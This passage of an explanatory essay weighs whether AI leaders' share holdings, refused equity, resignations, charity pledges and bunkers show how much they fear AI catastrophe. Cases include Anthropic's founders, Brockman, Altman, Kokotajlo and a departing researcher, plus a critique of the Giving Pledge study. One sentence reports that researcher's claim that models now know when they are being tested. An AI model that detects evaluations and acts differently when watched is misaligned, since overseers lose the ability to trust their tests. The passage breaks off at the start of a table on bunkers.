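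The small sale is weak evidence of whether the founders fear catastrophe, because $280 million was enough to satisfy either a frightened person's wish to spend or a calm person's wish to have some money outside one volatile company. How the founders use the money might be more informative, particularly if any of them spends it quickly on reducing the risk, but the filings that report their share sales don't cover that.

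### Greg Brockman and OpenAI

OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, so outsiders know about its founders' wealth largely from a lawsuit. Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, sued Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for turning it into a business. Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money in the company (Associated Press, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026). That would be about 3.5% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. *Chi è Greg Brockman* (Park, 2026) reports that Forbes later estimated his whole fortune at $25.5 billion. The two figures may differ because no stock exchange sets a price for OpenAI's shares.

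Brockman's stake is thus larger than any Anthropic founder's. He testified that he had planned to give OpenAI's nonprofit $100,000 but never did (The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*). In 2017 Altman gave him a share of Altman's family office, the firm that manages Altman's private wealth, which was then worth $10 million. Brockman also owned shares in Cerebras at times when OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on its chips, and he had argued that OpenAI should buy or merge with the company. He told the court he had disclosed the investment to colleagues.

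Musk's lawyers also used Brockman's private diary. In a 2017 entry, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He wasn't writing for investors, so the entry is decent evidence that he wanted to become very rich, but he could have wanted that whether he thought AI was safe or deadly. If he also feared AI in 2017, the wish for money might have led him to build it anyway, which is a different failing from not believing in the danger.

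Musk's side chose this evidence to make Brockman look greedy, and a jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Brockman stated the size of his stake in his own testimony, so the verdict doesn't change that figure. The figures in circulation for Ilya Sutskever's stake in OpenAI come from weak sources, not testimony, and it is better to draw no conclusion from them.

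### Musk and Zuckerberg

Musk and Zuckerberg became rich before the current race to build AI, so their holdings are even harder to interpret. Musk's fortune comes largely from the carmaker Tesla and from SpaceX. He sold no shares when SpaceX listed in June 2026, but neither did any other existing shareholder, because the company sold only new shares. He then accepted a 366-day lock-up and wrote that he wasn't selling any shares. He has a much stronger motive than Anthropic's founders to keep his shares for control. He was due to keep more than 82% of SpaceX's votes after the listing, and Bourgi points out that his shares could give him more say if SpaceX merges with Tesla, an idea he supports.

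Zuckerberg's fortune comes from Facebook, which went public in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT appeared. His shares in Meta, its parent company, carry extra votes, so selling them would reduce his control over a social media business as well as an AI laboratory. He would have this reason to keep them even if he had never thought about extinction.

### Financial interest as a source of bias

A large stake can affect a person's beliefs as well as reveal them. People find it easier to accept an argument that makes them richer, even when they are sincere. The head of Musk's family office reasoned this way about Brockman after learning of Altman's 2017 gift to him, and warned in an email that Brockman would have "greater allegiance to Sam". When a lawyer asked Brockman in court whether he was loyal to Altman, he said he didn't know he would "say it quite like that".

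The clearest case in which shares may have influenced a decision about an AI company came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. His removal threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares, campaigned for his return, and the board reinstated him after five days (TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*). Many employees may have supported Altman because they thought he was good at his job, but they also had a lot of money at stake. Outsiders, and perhaps the employees themselves, can't tell how much the money influenced them.

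Anthropic's founders now have much more at stake than those employees did. If the company delayed a model for safety reasons and its share price fell by 10%, Dario Amodei would lose nearly $2 billion on paper, about 110 times the roughly $18 million Anthropic paid him in 2025. Founder LLC allows the founders to ignore other shareholders who object to the delay, but their own losses could still influence them, since they are among the company's largest individual shareholders. Their plan to give most of the money away only partly reduces this incentive, because a founder who hopes to fund a lot of charity also wants the shares to be valuable.

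It is less clear whether this interest would raise or lower the risk a founder states. He might convince himself that the risk is low so that he can keep building with a clear conscience, or give a high estimate because frightening investors helps his company. The bias is probably stronger in decisions about particular models, where caution can clearly cost him money, than in a general estimate of extinction risk, which doesn't commit him to anything. When someone with $20 billion of AI shares says that a model is safe enough to release, we should want confirmation from people who don't own any.

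A promise Amodei made at the listing could eventually test how strong this bias is. At the opening bell, he said that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). He gave up little by saying this. If Anthropic later holds back a profitable model while a rival releases one, and Anthropic's shares fall, he will have lost money by keeping the promise, which will give outsiders a costly signal.

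### Why a large stake doesn't mean a low estimate of extinction risk

The founders' holdings are good evidence that they expect Anthropic to be very valuable if humanity survives, but poor evidence of how likely they think survival is. A founder who fears extinction gains nothing by swapping his shares for bonds or cash, as the comparison of portfolios showed.

The founders' stakes also grew in value with Anthropic, which they started in 2021, and they never decided to put $20 billion each into an AI company. Two years before the listing plans of summer 2026, investors valued the whole company at less than $20 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. A single founder's remaining shares are now worth about that much. Keeping those shares is a less striking choice than buying $20 billion of them would be, because it only requires doing nothing, and tax, the lock-up and the fear of alarming investors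 all discourage selling.

Keeping shares could still be evidence that a founder does not fear catastrophe if AI is deadliest when it is most profitable, because a founder who feared it would then want fewer shares. But the evidence is weak if nearly every founder would have kept most of their shares anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of worried founders and 95% of unworried ones would have sold as little as these seven did. An observer who began with a 50% chance that a founder was worried should lower it to 49%.

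The lock-up will loosen in about mid-May 2027, when each founder may sell up to 29% of his locked-up shares, worth about $5.7 billion at the listing price. A big sale then would suggest that a founder thinks the shares are overpriced or no longer wants most of his wealth in one company. It wouldn't show that he expects extinction, particularly if he puts the money into thirty-year government bonds.

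## What does it show when someone turns the money down?

Sam Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, which investors reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026)). His salary is around $76,000 a year, according to NDTV Profit, while Greg Brockman's OpenAI stake is worth nearly $30 billion. Altman's explanations suggest that fear had little to do with his choice to go without shares, even though it resembles the refused fortune in the invented example, which was strong evidence of worry.

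### Why Altman has no shares

Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Senator John Kennedy replied that Altman needed a lawyer or an agent (NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman opens up about being fired by the board*). Altman said he did the job because he loved it. A year later, on the *All-In* podcast, he said the reason was that OpenAI's nonprofit needed a board on which most directors had no financial interest in the company, and he had been happy to be one of them.

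Neither explanation involves danger. A chief executive who thought AI was perfectly safe would have had the same reasons to go without shares, so the choice is almost no evidence that Altman feared AI. It did seem to show that he wasn't running OpenAI to get rich.

Altman also gave up less than the $87.5 billion that 7% of OpenAI would be worth at the latest valuation. A refusal is evidence of what a person believed when he made it, so we should measure its cost by what he could have expected then. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, its shares might easily have ended up worthless. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had considered giving Altman 7% of the company, which could have added $10 billion to his wealth. He told staff there were no current plans for a "giant equity stake" (Fortune (2024)), and it is unclear whether he refused the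 7% or the board never offered it.

By autumn 2026 Altman regretted the decision. He told *Vanity Fair*, in an interview published on 5 October, that having no equity was a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He told the podcaster Raj Shamani that his reasons had seemed good at the time, but the decision had confused people because founders normally own part of their companies (Infobae, 2026, *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales*). At the DealBook Summit on 18 November, Brockman said he had urged Altman to take equity, and Altman answered, "I should have listened to Greg."

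Turning down money could destroy trust, because people who can't find the usual motive look for another one. Altman told *Vanity Fair* that there was no more "stuff" he wanted, and when the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true". Someone who has plenty of money and cares more about influence gives up little by turning down more.

These regrets fit the view that he did not refuse the shares out of concern about catastrophe. If he had thought it wrong to profit from a dangerous technology, he probably would not have said later that he should have taken the shares because people would have trusted him more. Still, he gave up nothing by expressing these regrets, and they would also be convenient if OpenAI wanted to give him shares before a listing.

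### How disinterested is he?

Forbes estimated Altman's other investments at $3 billion (Forbes India's *Sam Altman*). They include stakes in the social network Reddit, the payments company Stripe and the fusion company Helion. According to evidence at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman's holdings in companies that deal with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. If both figures are about right, most of his fortune is in companies that deal with the one he runs.

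Altman replied that he had recused himself from decisions where he had a conflict of interest. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that he steered contracts to his own companies, but he still has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, because a supplier in which he owns shares gains from it whoever signs the contract. He also has what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run.

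Altman nevertheless has much less money riding on OpenAI's valuation than Brockman, who would lose about $3 billion if it fell by 10%. Altman's lack of equity is therefore more useful for judging his possible bias than his beliefs. When he says a delay is worth the lost revenue, he isn't giving up billions of his own, so he has one less reason to resist it. His support for a delay is also weaker evidence of fear than Brockman's would be.

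### Daniel Kokotajlo and the right to criticise

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time AGI arrived. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even admitting that the agreement existed. Employees who quit usually lose only unvested shares, but those who refused to sign could also lose all their vested equity, which they already owned. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage quoted by Willison, said this equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

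Kokotajlo didn't sign. He explained why on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, after a user called simeon_c suggested that funders compensate him. He found the equity hard to value but thought it was at least 85% of his family's net worth and, when asked, confirmed that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 given up. An Anthropic founder with a $20 billion fortune would have to give up about $17 billion to lose the same share.

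Kokotajlo said he refused to sign because he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI. He wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, or whether the sacrifice was worth it. He could have signed and either kept the money and worked quietly on something else, or given it to AI safety. One commenter asked whether giving it away would have done more good than his freedom to speak. Another thought that people who sign such agreements with a leading AI company should be ruled out of leadership in AI safety. If Kokotajlo expected others to agree, refusing also protected his future career, which partly made up for the money he lost.

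He seems to have kept the shares in the end. After Piper's reporting in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it (Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Gizmodo noted that Altman had reportedly signed documents containing such provisions, which makes his claim harder to believe. OpenAI then released most former employees from the ban on criticism and told them it would not cancel vested shares, whether or not they had signed.

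This reversal barely weakens the evidence, because Kokotajlo made his choice before it happened. He might have hoped that OpenAI wouldn't carry out its threat, and one commenter doubted that the threat would hold up in court. But even if he thought the chance of losing the shares was only 50%, few people would risk 85% of their wealth at those odds for the right to make criticisms they hadn't worked out yet.

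The revolt of OpenAI's staff in November 2023 was much less costly. Altman said at Davos in January 2024 that about 98% of employees had signed a letter threatening to resign if the board didn't reinstate him. He thought this unusual because resigning "would have torched everyone's equity", which was most of many employees' wealth. But Microsoft had offered them jobs, and Altman's return protected their shares. The threat worked, so they never had to give up any money.

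### Jacob Coxon, two months early

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months. Employees have to stay for six months before any of their equity vests, so he left with none (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). The value of the grant isn't public. If he had stayed, his first shares would have vested about a week and a half before Anthropic's listing.

Coxon left two months before he could collect his shares. Many people who hated their jobs would have stayed that long for a large payment. He told AFP that highly dangerous AI systems could exist by the end of 2027, less than sixteen months after he left, so two more months would have been about an eighth of the time he thought might remain. Someone who expected the danger in 2050 could have collected the shares first and lost almost nothing by waiting. His early exit is therefore evidence that he expected the danger soon,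 as well as that he feared it.

A week before resigning, he had arranged a less drastic change, moving from training models to safety research at Anthropic, but this didn't lift what he called a "feeling of impending doom". He said the money barely affected his decision (The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*).

It may have been easier for Coxon to ignore the money because he still had shares in OpenAI, where he had worked since 2023. He hasn't disclosed how many. At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked why he didn't give up the shares. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money", but said, "I like money, bro" (NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*), and that he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. A few days later, after people mocked him online, he committed to donating their full value to AI safety organisations.

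The OpenAI shares make it harder to judge how much he sacrificed at Anthropic, because he may already have been rich enough that another grant mattered little to him. But he is open about liking money and presumably didn't enjoy losing some, so indifference to wealth doesn't explain why he left when he did.

Coxon's conduct is also a test of the argument about founders' holdings. He had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and had given up equity to leave, but he kept his OpenAI shares because he wanted the money. Anyone who concluded from those shares alone that he wasn't afraid would have been wrong.

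Coxon's earlier conduct would have been just as misleading. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and he stayed in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, after a friend urged him to leave because it could be dangerous for the world (Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*). Coxon said he was already worried about superintelligence then, but assumed governments would slow development down if they had to.

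### Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, after about ten years there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. He also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work.

No reliable public figure exists for what leaving Google cost Hinton. Google had bought his small company for $44 million in 2013, so he probably didn't need the salary. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably collected their stock. She doesn't mention Hinton, but the same was probably true of him. At 75, his main alternative was to retire without saying anything, so he didn't turn down much money by leaving. Hinton's warnings deserve attention because of his expertise,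 but as a financial sacrifice his departure is much weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign.

### Why a refusal is stronger evidence than a shareholding

Almost any founder would keep most of their shares, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. But few people risk most of their family's wealth to be able to criticise an employer, or quit two months before a payment without a better job to go to. The common reasons for leaving a company, such as a higher salary elsewhere, don't explain what Kokotajlo and Coxon did.

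Leaving a laboratory does not by itself show that someone has turned down money. When Shamani asked why Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had left, Altman said that many people "only trust themselves" to build this technology because so much is at stake. He may be right about their motives, but people who leave to start a rival company, as Amodei did, give up one chance of wealth for another.

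Staying at a lab isn't good evidence that someone is unworried, either. Evan Hubinger was leading alignment research at Anthropic when he responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Marcus Williams was still monitoring AI agents at OpenAI when he put the risk of human extinction within a decade at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These are only statements, but there is no obvious reason to think Hubinger and Williams less sincere than Coxon, and Coxon himself told his Stanford audience that he might have done more good by staying and could even go back.

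#### Few cases, and none of them chief executives

Outsiders don't know how many people have refused money. Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on long-term risks had left within several months (Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*). Some may have signed the exit agreement reluctantly, and others may have refused without telling anyone. The agreement forbade people to mention it, so nobody could have counted either group at the time. The known cases are the ones that attracted publicity, such as Coxon's, whose resignation post got more than 115 million views.

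Attention can be a reward too, and so can compensation. Repaying people who refuse to sign, as simeon_c proposes, would help more people speak freely but make each refusal weaker evidence of worry. Suppose that 40% of worried employees and 20% of unworried ones refuse when a donor promises to cover the loss. The likelihood ratio is then 2, compared with 10 for the invented executive who refused a fortune, and a refusal raises the probability that someone is worried from 50% to only 67%.

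The people who made these sacrifices were also employees, and a chief executive faces a different choice. Coxon was one of hundreds of similar researchers, so his absence probably made little difference to how fast Anthropic built its models. If Amodei resigned, he would lose a lot of influence over how a leading laboratory handles the danger, so he could be as frightened as Coxon and still stay. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but he gave up very little by saying so, and Coxon's sacrifice doesn't make that statement stronger evidence of what Amodei believes.

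#### Sincere people can be wrong

Some critics see Coxon's resignation as part of a plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. The equity he gave up is a reason to believe that he meant what he said, but not that AI will kill everyone. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away their property because they sincerely but mistakenly believed the world would end that October.

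Coxon had better evidence than they did, since he had helped to train the models he was worried about. He told Mills, for example, that models now know when people are testing them. But thousands of others have worked on the same systems, and many disagree with him about what will happen. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

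## What do promises to give the money away show?

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon had far less to turn down. But Coxon lost his Anthropic shares the day he resigned, while the founders have set no date for their gifts and can still change their minds.

### The reason Amodei gave

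Dario Amodei set out the promise in his January 2026 essay, among remedies for the damage AI could do to jobs and equality. He wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help, and that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". He compared today's fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose wealth equalled about 2% of America's annual output. Musk has already passed that mark, and Amodei thinks AI could create personal fortunes in the trillions. In February he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power gathering in his industry "almost overnight, almost by accident", Fortune (2026) reported.

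Amodei offers the promise as a response to social upheaval, not extinction, and he discusses AI that escapes human control elsewhere in the essay. The promise doesn't necessarily show that he fears upheaval, either. He does warn other billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". Someone who feared that mob might promise to give his money away to calm it, but someone who thought it unfair to be so rich might make the same promise.

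Amodei also wanted to give money away long before he had much of it. In 2010, as a student, he became the 43rd member of Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities (Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026)). At least 50 current and former Anthropic staff have made the same promise, including his co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark, as well as Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Amodei might well have pledged most of a fortune from software or medicine too, so the 80% promise is better evidence of his values than of his beliefs about AI.

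### What the promise would cost a founder

Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the promise at the price from Anthropic's last private funding round. At the listing price, the founders' combined stake gives a larger sum:

- 1.69 billion shares × $83 = $140 billion
- 80% of $140 billion = $112 billion promised
- $140 billion − $112 billion = $28 billion kept, or $4 billion each

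A founder who sold that $4 billion of shares and paid 37% in tax could spend $50 million a year for fifty years, even without earning any interest. The amount left over has also grown a lot. In January, Fore cited a Forbes estimate, already out of date, that put each founder's entire fortune at $3.7 billion. A founder who kept the promise at November's price would still be richer than Forbes estimated he was when Amodei published the essay.

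Keeping the promise would therefore hardly affect how a founder lives. He would give up the chance to leave another $16 billion to his family, to spend it on politics or a new company, or to decide in ten years that he wants it for something else. He might not give up much influence over how charities use the money. Sataua notes that the founders could use private foundations or donor-advised funds, which would let them keep choosing or recommending who receives it.

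They wouldn't have to give up power over Anthropic either. A founder who keeps just 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing stays in Founder LLC, so they could give away the other 98% and still have a say in the controlling vote. Amodei wrote about giving away both wealth and power, but the 80% promise covers only wealth.

Someone who expects catastrophe also expects to give up less by making a distant promise. Suppose a founder plans to hand over his shares in 2040. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive by then, he sees only a 50% chance of having to part with them. A founder who thinks AI will make everyone rich may not expect to miss the money at all. But a founder with neither belief could easily make the same promise, because people will admire him for it long before he has to give anything up. Outsiders therefore learn very little about a founder's beliefs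 from his willingness to promise.

### Which commitments can people take back?

Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes. They aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients. A founder could therefore make a pledge without meaning it and risk little except damage to their reputation if they publicly broke it.

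About half of Anthropic's employees have made a firmer commitment by pledging shares to charity under a matching scheme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer staff. Employees can't take back shares already in donor-advised funds, but other shares are still only pledged, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

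With matching, a longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million of shares sends $4 million to charity. That would strongly appeal to a generous person whether or not they feared AI, so taking part is weak evidence of fear. It is better evidence of generosity, because the extra $3 million goes to charity and not to the employee.

Anthropic, rather than its founders personally, gave the Public Benefit Fund its 846.8 million shares. The company describes the fund as a new entity whose stake will increase as the company grows. The board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that this baseline is the listing price, which would put the first increase at about $124.50 a share. All of Anthropic's shareholders bear the cost of the fund. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so their part of the cost is roughly $7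 billion, or $1 billion each.

News reports often quote a total of $156 billion for Anthropic's charitable commitments. That was TechCrunch's estimate at $95 a share, and it leaves out the founders' promise. The table values each commitment at $83 a share, so its figures for employees and matching are scaled down from TechCrunch's.

| Commitment | Who pays | Value at $83 a share | Can the giver take it back? |
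|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' promise | The seven founders | $112 billion | Yes |
| Employees' pledged shares | Individual employees | About $20 billion | Not once the shares are in a donor-advised fund |
| Company matching | All shareholders | About $46 billion | Depends on the terms of the scheme |
| Public Benefit Fund | All shareholders | $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has set no timetable for spending |

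### Altman and two early investors in Anthropic

Sam Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the pledge in 2010 to persuade billionaires to give away at least half of their wealth, and it had nearly 260 members by the end of 2025 (Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025)). Musk and Zuckerberg are members too. If Altman's investments are worth the $3 billion that Forbes estimated, giving away half would leave him with $1.5 billion, and he could make the donation in his will. He has promised a smaller proportion of his wealth than Anthropic's founders have, and he is just as free to change his mind.

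Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, has already parted with his Anthropic shares. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved them into a nonprofit in 2025 so that the couple wouldn't profit from them, according to a spokesperson quoted in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). They did this before the listing and without having made an 80% promise. Their philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety. Moskovitz was already very rich from Facebook, so the transfer was a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for someone whose whole fortune was in Anthropic. The couple may also have wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, because they fund people who criticise AI companies.

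Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has paid for research on extinction risk for many years. Like Coxon, he has owned AI shares while worrying about extinction. His grants are better evidence of his fears than a general promise to give to charity, because a donor who wasn't worried about extinction would have little reason to fund that research.

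### How well do billionaires keep such promises?

People who doubt the founders often cite a finding that only 36% of Giving Pledge signers who have died kept their promise. It comes from *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a study by Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) for the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank. They found 22 American individuals or couples who had signed and since died, and judged that eight (36%) had given away at least half of their wealth, in life or by will. Some people say this figure covers the original signers, but only 14 of the 22 signed in 2010.

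The study calculates how much each person gave as:

charitable giving ÷ (wealth at death + charitable giving)

Adding gifts to wealth in the denominator makes sense for gifts made during a person's life, since the money would otherwise still be theirs. But the study also counts gifts by will as charitable giving, and that money is still part of a person's wealth on the day they die. Read literally, the formula counts it twice in the denominator. Suppose a woman gives nothing during her life and leaves $6 billion of her $10 billion estate to charity. Her score is 6 ÷ (10 + 6), or 37.5%, so she fails even though she gave away 60% of her estate.

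Collins and colleagues don't seem to apply the formula consistently. The hotel heir Barron Hilton died with $4.5 billion and gave $3.6 billion in total, which works out to 44% under the formula, but the study lists him at 77% and counts him as a success. They do seem to apply it to the banker David Rockefeller, who died with $3.3 billion and gave away $1.7 billion, including $700 million from his estate. The study puts his score at roughly a third. Counting the $700 million only once raises it to 40%, still short of half. Correcting this double counting in other cases could raise the 36% but not lower it.

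The study also leaves one of the 22 dead signers unaccounted for, since it counts eight who kept the pledge and 13 who fell short. It puts the combined wealth of all 22 at $43.4 billion but that of the 14 original signers among them at $59 billion, so at least one figure must be wrong. Donor-advised funds don't have to name their donors, so the researchers may have missed some gifts. Some estates are also unsettled. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, died in 2018 with $20 billion, and it may be years before anyone knows how much of it goes to charity.

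The institute isn't neutral either. eJewishPhilanthropy's *SURVEY SAYS* describes it as generally critical of the policies that have enabled people to become so rich. But the institute has published its data for others to check. Chuck Collins, who led the team, is an heir to the Oscar Mayer meat fortune and gave away his inheritance, according to Fortune (2025).

Even if every classification were correct, 22 cases would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. If we treat them as a sample of billionaires who make such promises, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 57%. Signers who fall short may also still give away some of their wealth. By the study's count, the average dead signer gave away 43%. If Anthropic's founders gave the same proportion of their shares, charity would receive about $60 billion, a little over half of what they have promised.

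These promises can differ in practice. Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, gave away his entire $8 billion before he died. Albert Ueltschi, an aviation businessman, signed the pledge a month before his death in 2012, but his will left money to charity only if there was an estate tax when he died. The tax was in force, so the charities received the money.

The living signers include two AI leaders who have given away little of their wealth so far. By the study's formula and its 2025 figures, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had given about 4%, and Musk about 2%. Neither has broken the pledge, since both can still give later. Their fortunes grew much faster than their donations. Zuckerberg and Chan had $4 billion when they signed in 2010 and $243 billion in July 2025.

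Some of these gifts also cost the donor much less than they appear to. Musk gave $5.7 billion of Tesla shares to his own foundation in 2021, the same year he sold more than $16 billion of Tesla stock. Collins and colleagues estimate that the gift brought him $4.6 billion in tax benefits. Giving the shares away may therefore have left him only about $1.1 billion worse off than selling them would have.

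None of the 22 is much like an Anthropic founder. Amodei's student pledge is some reason to expect more of him than of a billionaire who took up charity in old age. But early pledges don't guarantee good conduct. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, also joined Giving What We Can and later went to prison for fraud.

### When would a frightened donor give?

Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe or transform the world within a few years has a reason to give soon. A grant for AI safety can't help if it comes after AI has killed everyone, and a grant for malaria treatment may be unnecessary once AI has cured malaria. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that the sense of "extreme peril" around AI should make new AI donors act more urgently than earlier tycoons did.

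Rising share prices favour waiting. Let *q* be the chance that a gift comes too late to help if the donor waits, and let *G* be the number of times the shares are expected to multiply in the meantime, if it doesn't come too late. Waiting does more good if:

*G* × (1 − *q*) > 1

Suppose a founder thinks there is a 50% chance that his money will be useless in four years. He should still wait to sell his shares if he expects them to more than double in value by then. Such a rise is plausible for Anthropic, since a founder who sold $1 million of shares in April 2026 to pay for safety research could have raised $3.2 million by waiting for the listing. But this calculation overstates the case for waiting, because research takes years and a laboratory that gets its money just before the dangerous models arrive can't do much with it.

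A donor who expects the price to rise can still give now, by putting shares in a donor-advised fund and letting them grow there. The rising price is therefore a poor reason to keep the right to take the money back, though it is a good reason to delay spending it. Amodei even keeps the voting rights to the 4.6 million shares already in such funds, which were worth about $380 million at the listing price. If he gave them himself, he has already committed more to charity than the $280 million he received from his sale in November.

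Taxes are a better reason for delay. An American can generally deduct gifts of shares only up to 30% of a year's income. Amodei made roughly $300 million from his share sale and pay in 2026, so he could deduct about $90 million that year. If he gave away all $16 billion at once, he would lose most of the tax relief. An accountant would therefore advise him to spread his gifts over many years, but that would be bad advice for a founder who thought the world had four years left.

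Giving billions of dollars away well is also difficult. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that putting such money to work is "not an automatic step". A founder running a fast-growing company may not have had time to decide what to support. Others might want to wait until AI has transformed society, if they think the most important causes, such as the welfare of digital minds, will only become clear then.

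The cause a donor chooses can reveal more about their beliefs than the date of the gift. A large early gift to either AI safety or global health fits a belief that catastrophe is near, but the gift to global health could also come from ordinary kindness. Anthropic itself has mostly supported causes related to jobs and communities. Canelakes lists $200 million for research on AI and the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

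These choices fit Amodei's stated worry about upheaval, but the company made them, not the founders personally. They also don't show that Anthropic thinks extinction unlikely, because the company pays for safety research from its ordinary budget and may believe that this does more good than any grant. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one of the founders would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Such a donation would be odd for someone who expected the children to die before they could spend the money, though a founder might also give to stay on good terms with the government.

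### A bet on Amodei's generosity

A sceptic on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money, argued that people rarely keep pledges like Amodei's. The average billionaire, he wrote, talks constantly about the great things he will do with his wealth. He offered to bet at even odds that Amodei would report less than $1 billion in donations before June 2027. Gifts to any registered American charity would count, but only once the money had been transferred.

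The sceptic's opponent thought the founders deserved more trust than an average billionaire. As a graduate student, Amodei had given $10,000, probably well over 10% of his income, to GiveWell, which looks for the most effective charities. The sceptic said the donation shifted his view only slightly. He distinguished the founders from Anthropic's employees, many of whom he expected to give a lot, and he preferred to count donations as they were made.

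His opponent expected, with low confidence, that the founders would give significantly more than $1 billion between them by 2030. He reasoned that even if Amodei gave little, the six others would probably each be worth more than $10 billion by then. But he conceded that their decisions would be related, that they might hold back until after 2027, and that they had strong incentives to use their capital to win the AI race. In a similar discussion, one commenter predicted that employees would give early because many expect powerful AI soon. Another worried that they would be so busy that they put off deciding until it was too late.

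The sceptic also said he would be impressed if the founders sold a combined $1 billion of shares and gave all the money to charities that need time to prepare. In November they sold nearly twice that much, but they haven't announced that they will give it all away, so they have met only the easier condition, selling the shares.

A gift of $1 billion would take about 12 million of Amodei's shares at the listing price. This is only 5% of what he kept, and about a sixteenth of what he has promised. But it is more than three times what he raised in November, so he would need to give shares as well as cash. His lock-up won't start to loosen until mid-May 2027. If it bars him from giving shares away as well as selling them, as the restrictions on many employees do, he will have about two weeks to make most of the gift before the bet ends. The sceptic could easily win, and his chances would be nearly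 as good against a founder who was terrified of AI as against one who wasn't worried at all.

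## Do bunkers and survival retreats show fear of AI?

Shelters are weak evidence that AI leaders fear AI. Most owners who have named a danger named something other than AI, and several made their preparations long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A shelter is also so cheap for a billionaire that a small worry about war or disease would justify one. Shelters are still the favourite evidence of people who suspect that AI leaders are more frightened than they admit, because owners have to pay for a shelter upfront, whereas a promise to give money away costs nothing until the donor keeps it.

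### What is known about each case

| Person | What he reportedly has or planned | Original source | Danger he named |
|---|---|---|---|
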